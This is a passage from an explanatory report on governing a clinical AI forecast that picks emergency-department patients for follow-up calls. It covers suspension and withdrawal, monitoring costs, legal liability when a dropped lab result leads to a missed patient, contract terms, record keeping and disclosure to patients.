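| A fault affects the shared model or the conversion of codes | Head of IT | Every Curiosity forecast |

The follow-up nurse should see a plain notice in place of the list, such as "Forecasts suspended since 8:40 am. Use the backup rule." An empty list would be dangerous because the nurse could take it to mean that nobody needs a call. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* advises giving clinical staff named contacts and a plan for downtime. The emergency doctors also need to know about the suspension, so that they can request calls for patients who worry them.

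The department's backup is the earlier-visit rule. It produces about 150 calls a quarter instead of 101, so a long suspension needs a second nurse or a narrower rule, such as requiring two earlier visits. Staff should work from the backup rule one morning each quarter, while the list still works, so that they remember how.

Suspension doesn't help patients who have already gone home with a wrong forecast. If the blood results were missing for five days before anyone noticed, about 55 patients will have gone home by then, and the nurse should review all their records. Before the list returns, IT staff repair the fault, the senior analyst reruns the forecasts for the affected days, and the chief nurse approves the restart.

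### Withdrawing it for good

Because each file has an expiry date, withdrawal is the default unless someone makes a case for renewal. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposed similar "sunset" clauses for systems that nobody can monitor properly, along with a plan for safely removing any system that fails. The department should also withdraw the forecast if a trial shows that the calls don't help, if a simple rule works as well, or if no one is willing to take responsibility for it.

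A fall in AUROC alone doesn't justify withdrawing a forecast. If it fell because the calls work, removing the model would harm patients, as van Amsterdam and colleagues warn. Before withdrawing a forecast for poor performance, the analysts should check the results for unflagged patients and for any whose calls the software withheld.

Hospitals have little experience of withdrawing AI systems. Wang and Wang reviewed operational AI systems and found only one direct case of permanent withdrawal, a chatbot at a government hospital in Southeast Asia. The hospital launched it in December 2023 and stopped it in February 2025, because few people used it and it overlapped with other systems.

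*Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (Packer, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff two months after an NHS trust withdrew a tool that prioritised chest X-rays. Some described relief and others a loss of clinical value, and one of the five reporting staff who answered had grown reliant on the tool. Only 40 of 187 people replied, so the survey can't show how common these reactions were. The researchers propose three phases for withdrawing a tool: an assessment beforehand, a gradual transition and support afterwards.

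The assessment for the calls would identify who uses the list, including anyone who shouldn't. During a one-month transition, the nurse would work from the backup rule while the software continued to store forecasts without displaying them, so the analysts could see which patients the rule missed. IT staff would then remove the list and delete references to it from training materials. The hospital should keep the old forecasts, version records and call logs, because a patient may complain years later about not being called.

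### What monitoring costs

Economic evaluations of medical AI often omit the costs of implementing and running it. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 such evaluations, of which 57% reported operating costs and 28% reported implementation costs. Few figures on staff time have been published. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, or about 58 hours per model.

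The department's plan would take a similar amount of time. Checking the number of flags for ten minutes a week takes 9 hours a year. Four quarterly reports at 8 hours each take 32 hours, and testing two updates at 16 hours each takes another 32, for a total of 73 hours. The daily data check adds 61 hours, but one check can cover all Curiosity forecasts. A hospital with 30 approved uses would need about 2,250 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time analyst works.

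If the model were used only for the calls, it would take 218 hours of staff time a year, 134 for monitoring and 84 for the calls. The backup rule needs about 123 hours of calls and almost no monitoring, and it identifies 22 of the 40 returning patients each quarter, compared with the model's 24. The rule is therefore the better choice on total staff time. The model becomes more attractive if nurses are much scarcer than analysts, or if Epic builds the reports and regression tests into its software, so that the analysts only have to read the results.

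## Assigning responsibility for decisions and harm

Even a forecast that passes every check will miss patients. The department's list misses 16 of the 40 patients who return and need admission each quarter, and some of those 16 will come to serious harm.

Suppose a 61-year-old man arrives on a Tuesday evening with pain in the lower left of his abdomen. The doctor sees that his white cell count is high, diagnoses gastroenteritis and sends him home at 9:40 pm. In 9 of his 225 simulated timelines, he returns and needs admission, so his forecast is 4% and he isn't on the call list. On Friday he comes back with a perforated bowel, which has caused septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure due to infection. He survives after two weeks in intensive care.

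An analyst later finds that the white cell count never reached the model. The laboratory had started using a second analyser at night. It reported results under a code that Epic's software didn't recognise, so the software dropped them without warning. With the count included, the forecast is 13%, and the nurse would have tried to phone him.

The man's return doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong, but the missing result is a reason to question it.

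### What each party knew and controlled

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | The examination and the high white cell count, but not the forecast | The diagnosis, the discharge, the advice on when to return and any request for a call |
| Hospital | That the laboratory had a new analyser, and that the list misses about 40% of returns | The laboratory feed, the threshold, the nurse's hours and the daily checks |
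| Approving committee | The test results, but nothing about this patient | Whether the department could use the forecast, and on what conditions |
| Epic | How it trained the model and how its software treats unknown codes | The code conversion, its warnings and the model version |

The doctor could have found the infection without any forecast. The hospital could have told its analysts about the new analyser, and the committee could have required a daily count of entries that the software failed to convert. Epic could have made the software report these entries. Any of these steps might have helped the man, so a claim could reasonably name several parties.

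### Negligence and product claims in the United States

Few courts have ruled on harm from clinical AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, some of them outside medicine. The courts didn't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a surgical microscope's software could affect a case about Curiosity.

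A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury. Courts usually compare the doctor's decision with what others in the specialty would have done. The man would argue that a careful emergency doctor would have ordered a scan. The forecast hardly matters to this claim, because the doctor never saw it.

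If the doctor had seen the 4% and relied on it, the man would have to show that this was unreasonable. Mello and Guha explain that this is difficult to show because a model can work well for some groups and badly for others, and the doctor may not know which patients it suits. The same test applies to a nurse who ignores a forecast of 13%. If the nurse had logged a reason at the time, such as "already has a surgical appointment tomorrow", the decision would be much easier to defend.

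The closest decided case is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, from Alabama in 2023. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Staff sent his measurements to HeartWise, whose software reported that his heart ultrasound was normal. He died of a different congenital heart condition 17 days after a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before he died.

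According to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, the state's supreme court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors because nobody had properly presented those claims to the lower court. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that following the software was negligent. The negligence claim against HeartWise failed, partly because its licence left final decisions to the doctors. But the court let a fraud claim against HeartWise continue because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's description of the programme. A supplier whose contract disclaims responsibility for medical decisions can therefore still face a claim over its advertising.

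*The hospital.* A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own failures in choosing, maintaining or supervising a tool. Mello and Guha describe a case in which patients sued an Atlanta hospital for failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. The patients could claim ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software had an administrative function. The man could similarly argue that the hospital changed its laboratory equipment without checking how this affected the forecasts. The committee acts for the hospital, so a claim about its approval would usually be a claim against the hospital.

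The department's own test would be evidence for both sides. It shows that the hospital knew the list would miss 16 returning patients a quarter. It also shows that the hospital measured the risk and chose a threshold for a stated reason, an explanation it could not give if it had never tested the forecast.

The man could bring a product liability claim against Epic, but product liability normally concerns physical goods, and American courts have been reluctant to apply it to software. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. Patients often lose because they can show that software failed but not why. The man can point to an unusually specific fault, and a warning about unknown codes is an obvious safer design. He could also cite *Lowe v. Cerner*, a case against another supplier of record software. The court upheld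 a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. Federal law blocks some state claims about devices that the FDA has cleared, but Epic could hardly use that defence for a forecast the FDA had never reviewed.

Anyone bringing a claim over the missed call would still have to show that it caused the harm. The nurse reaches about half of flagged patients. If a conversation had an 80% chance of bringing the man back in time, being on the list would have given him a 40% chance of avoiding septic shock. American courts usually require a more than 50% probability that the failure caused the harm, although some states allow compensation for a lost chance. The claim over the missed diagnosis is stronger, because a scan on Tuesday would probably have found the problem.

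### The revised European directive

The man would have an easier claim against Epic in the European Union. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, even when a supplier runs it remotely, and counts an AI developer as its manufacturer. He would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so they would apply to the integrated version of Curiosity if Epic released it in Europe in March 2027.

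A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. The call list has a similar purpose, but nobody expects it to include every patient who will return to hospital, so one missed patient wouldn't prove a defect. Software that discards blood results without warning is more likely to count as defective.

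The directive also makes the man's claim easier to prove. Once he has presented a plausible claim, the court can order Epic to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if Epic refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Epic can try to rebut these presumptions. It can't use a contract to exclude its liability to him, and a mistake by the doctor doesn't reduce what Epic owes him.

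Epic might argue that a forecast is information, which the directive says is not a product. The man could reply that his complaint concerns the program that calculated the forecast. Epic could also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to show for a dropped laboratory code.

Hospitals normally fall outside these rules because the directive doesn't cover services. But a hospital that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer, so one that built its own unapproved use of Curiosity could become liable even if it wasn't at fault.

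National law still mostly governs claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new rules, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient.

### How jurors judge accepting and rejecting AI advice

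American juries decide many negligence cases, and researchers have used invented cases to test how jurors might react. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose after advice from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision.

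Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care scored 5.77, and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When the system recommended an unusual dose, doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.09, and those who rejected it scored 4.55. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care therefore didn't protect the doctor.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment. Among 1,202 Americans, accepting standard advice scored 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, a gap of 0.71 compared with 1.90 in the first study. They also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctors rated accepting standard advice 6.03 and rejecting it 5.31, so having experts judge doesn't seem to remove the penalty for disagreeing with the software.

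A third experiment is closer to a missed patient. Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What the mock jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
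|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The man's case resembles the second and third rows, because the doctor and the software both missed his illness. An AI that made the same mistake did not significantly help or hurt the radiologist, but telling jurors how rarely the AI missed anything helped the radiologist. The department can calculate the equivalent figure from its test, in which 16 of 899 unflagged patients (1.8%) returned and needed admission.

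A nurse who skips a flagged patient would be in the same position as the radiologist who disagreed with the AI. The hospital's lawyer would want the jury to know that 76% of flagged patients don't return. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that Michael Bernstein, who led the study, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. A nurse who feared blame could likewise send too many patients back to the department.

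The way a radiologist reviews a scan also affects how mock jurors assign blame. In a later experiment by the same team, nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had reviewed it twice and made the same error. None of these participants heard opposing lawyers or discussed a verdict with other jurors, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often doctors will lose in court.

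### Who should bear the risk

Care providers currently bear most of the risk. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that Brian Anderson, the head of CHAI, said in October that providers are "the liable party" in most American states when they use an AI tool. The argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they see the patient, can overrule the software and already carry insurance. But Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls the technology.

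*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended. Under the AMA's policy, a hospital or supplier that requires staff to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. Developers would have to carry insurance and disclose their products' limits. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, since outsiders can't easily find faults in an opaque model. The device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

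Each group wants others to take more of the responsibility, so its position is weak evidence about what would best protect patients. The AMA still offers a good principle, which is that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

In the case of the man with the perforated bowel, this principle makes the doctor responsible for the diagnosis, the hospital for changing the analyser without telling its analysts, and Epic for software that discarded results without alerting anyone. If Epic had to pay for all the harm, the hospital would have less reason to check its own data feed. Both technical faults would remain if the doctor had to pay for it all, because the doctor didn't know about either.

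### A clinician in the loop

Suppliers and hospitals often defend a tool by saying that a clinician is in the loop, meaning that a person reviews its output before anyone acts. This was true for the 101 patients on the department's list, but nobody reviewed the forecasts for the other 899, including the man. Reading their records at 4 minutes each would take another 60 hours a quarter, nearly three times the nurse's existing workload for the calls.

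Automatic alerts have the same weakness. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a hypothetical hospital where software checks patients for sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the predicted risk is 25% or more. Nurses there used to screen every patient at the start of each shift. If they stopped, a patient at 24% would get neither an alert nor a nurse's screening. This is a good reason for the emergency department to keep letting doctors request calls.

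Even when the nurse does review the record, it doesn't show whether 13% is the right figure or whether a result failed to reach the model. It is fair to hold the nurse responsible for reading the record and making the decision, but not for the accuracy of the forecast, which only the analysts and Epic can test.

A hospital should use the phrase only if the person sees the output in time to act, has other information to compare it with, and can overrule it without penalty. If managers question every skipped call but never question an unnecessary one, the nurse soon stops overruling the list.

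### Contract terms and bargaining power

The contract between Epic and the hospital determines which costs each can recover from the other. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. This division is hard to apply to a probability, because a forecast that a patient has a 4% chance of returning isn't necessarily wrong if the patient returns. The contract should therefore name specific faults.

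| Term | What the hospital could ask for |
|---|---|
| Performance evidence | Calibration and sensitivity for each approved use, with results by patient group |
| Audit | Stored inputs and outputs in a form that the hospital's own analysts can read, including after the contract ends |
| Changes | The agreed notice periods, and immediate warning of any fault found at another hospital |
| Indemnity | Epic pays for harm from wrong code conversion, an unannounced change or forecasts outside an agreed calibration range |
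| Insurance | A minimum level of cover, with proof each year |
| Publication | Freedom to publish accuracy, fairness and safety results without Epic's approval |
| Investigation | Epic preserves its logs and answers technical questions within ten working days of a serious incident |

ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that suppliers may resist broad indemnities. The law firm also advises explicitly covering claims about algorithmic bias. A clinician writing for KevinMD (2026) criticises suppliers' terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. The hospital should reject any clause that makes its staff liable for Epic's faults.

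The 21st Century Cures Act bars suppliers of certified health record software from restricting what customers say about its usability, its security and their experience using it. The contract should still explicitly allow customers to publish accuracy and fairness results, so that an analyst doesn't need legal advice before publishing disappointing ones.

Mello and Guha argue that hospitals are in a buyer's market because many AI developers are competing for contracts and patient data. Epic has a much stronger bargaining position than those developers because it already has the contracts and the data, and a hospital can't credibly threaten to replace its whole record system over one indemnity clause.

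A hospital can refuse to switch on Epic's Curiosity model, and it loses little by waiting. Epic also needs hospitals to validate the model and publish good results, so early users have some bargaining power. Hospitals can strengthen their position by asking for the same terms through a user group or a shared purchasing organisation.

A hospital with little influence over Epic should first insist on stored outputs, notice of changes and freedom to publish. Epic gives up little by agreeing to these terms, and the hospital can't investigate harm without them. If Epic refuses an indemnity, the hospital can ask its own insurer whether its policy covers decisions made with the model, and avoid uses where a single mistake could be very expensive.

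### Reconstructing a random forecast

If an analyst reran the man's forecast a month later, the result might be 3% or 6%, and his record would also have changed. The hospital therefore has to save the forecast and the record as they were that night.

| Record | Entry for this patient |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model, code-conversion table and recalibration curve, which left his forecast unchanged |
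| Input | The exact tokens, and a list of entries the software couldn't convert |
| Simulation | 225 timelines, 9 with a return and admission, none unfinished |
| Random draw | The stored timelines, and the random seed if the software records it |
| Result | 4% against a threshold of 10%, calculated at 9:52 pm |
| Display | No forecast on the doctor's screen; no entry on Wednesday's call list |
| Action | No call and no request for one; the discharge advice he received |

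The list of unconverted entries matters most here, because an analyst who looked only at the ordinary record would see the high white cell count and assume the model had received it.

The random seed reproduces the timelines only with the same model, software and settings. Even then, graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token can alter the rest of a timeline. Storing the output is safer and takes little space. At 60 tokens per timeline and two bytes per token, 225 timelines take up 27 kilobytes. Even with the longest possible input, a year's 4,000 discharges take up less than 200 megabytes.

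The analyst can also use the stored figures to test whether random variation among the timelines kept the man off the list. If his model risk had been 10%, the probability of 9 or fewer returns in 225 timelines would be below 0.1%. Running too few timelines therefore can't explain the missed call, and the analyst should look at the input.

The hospital should keep these records for at least as long as a patient can sue. Under the European directive, the right to compensation generally expires after 10 years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

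### Reporting and reviewing the harm

Staff can easily report a wrong drug dose, but intensive care staff would not know that a call list had omitted a patient they were treating. The software should therefore produce a weekly list of unflagged patients who died, entered intensive care or had an emergency operation within 30 days of discharge. A clinician and an analyst can check each case for missing data. Staff also need a simple way to report problems that harmed nobody, such as a forecast that contradicts the patient's record.

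If the forecast is a regulated device in the United States, the hospital must tell both FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about any death the forecast may have caused or contributed to. It must also tell the manufacturer about any serious injury. If the forecast isn't a device, these duties don't apply, but the hospital should commit to telling Epic on the same day because other hospitals may have the same analyser. The guidance from Joint Commission and CHAI also encourages confidential reports of AI safety events, for example to a patient safety organisation, which collects and analyses reports from many hospitals.

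A review that ended with "the doctor missed the diagnosis" would leave the next night's blood results missing. The hospital should take these steps instead:

1. Staff follow the suspension procedure for missing data, including the review of patients who have already gone home.
2. Emergency doctors who don't know the outcome read the notes as they stood at 9:40 pm and say what they would have done. This limits hindsight.
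3. The reviewers ask why the laboratory didn't announce the change, why the daily check missed it and why the software gave no warning.
4. A named person makes each correction, and the committee checks that it works.

The daily check only detected when a whole type of data was missing for a day, so it couldn't detect a loss that affected only night-time results. The hospital could add a count of unconverted entries from each analyser. If most of the doctors in step 2 would have ordered a scan, the doctor involved may need training or supervision, but the hospital can also correct the other faults.

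### What to tell patients

Patients should learn about the calls before they go home. A discharge leaflet could say: "We use software to help choose which patients to phone. If we don't phone you, you could still become seriously ill." It should then list the symptoms that mean a patient must come back. The warning matters more than a description of the model, because patients who know about the calls may assume that not getting one means they are well.

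State laws on telling patients about AI differ, and many were written for other kinds of tools. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, which includes using it to recommend treatment based on the patient's record. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose their use of certain AI systems by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. That law refers to systems that interact with people, so it may not cover a forecast that only a nurse sees.

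Since January 2025, a California clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The law does not cover a nurse's own phone call, even though the hospital used a generative model to choose the patient. The hospital can avoid most of these distinctions by giving every patient the leaflet.

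After serious harm, the hospital should tell the patient what happened without waiting for a complaint. Pennsylvania requires a hospital to do this in writing within seven days of a serious event or its discovery. Most states prevent a patient's lawyer from using an expression of sympathy as evidence, but only some extend this protection to an admission of fault. The hospital may therefore want legal advice on how to word an apology, but it should not wait for that advice before telling the patient what happened.

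The hospital should tell the man that software estimated his risk at 4%, that it hadn't received his blood result, and that the nurse would otherwise have tried to phone him. It should also say that nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the septic shock, and that it is reviewing the decision to send him home as well. He should be able to ask questions, get a copy of the decision record and find out later what the hospital and Epic have changed.
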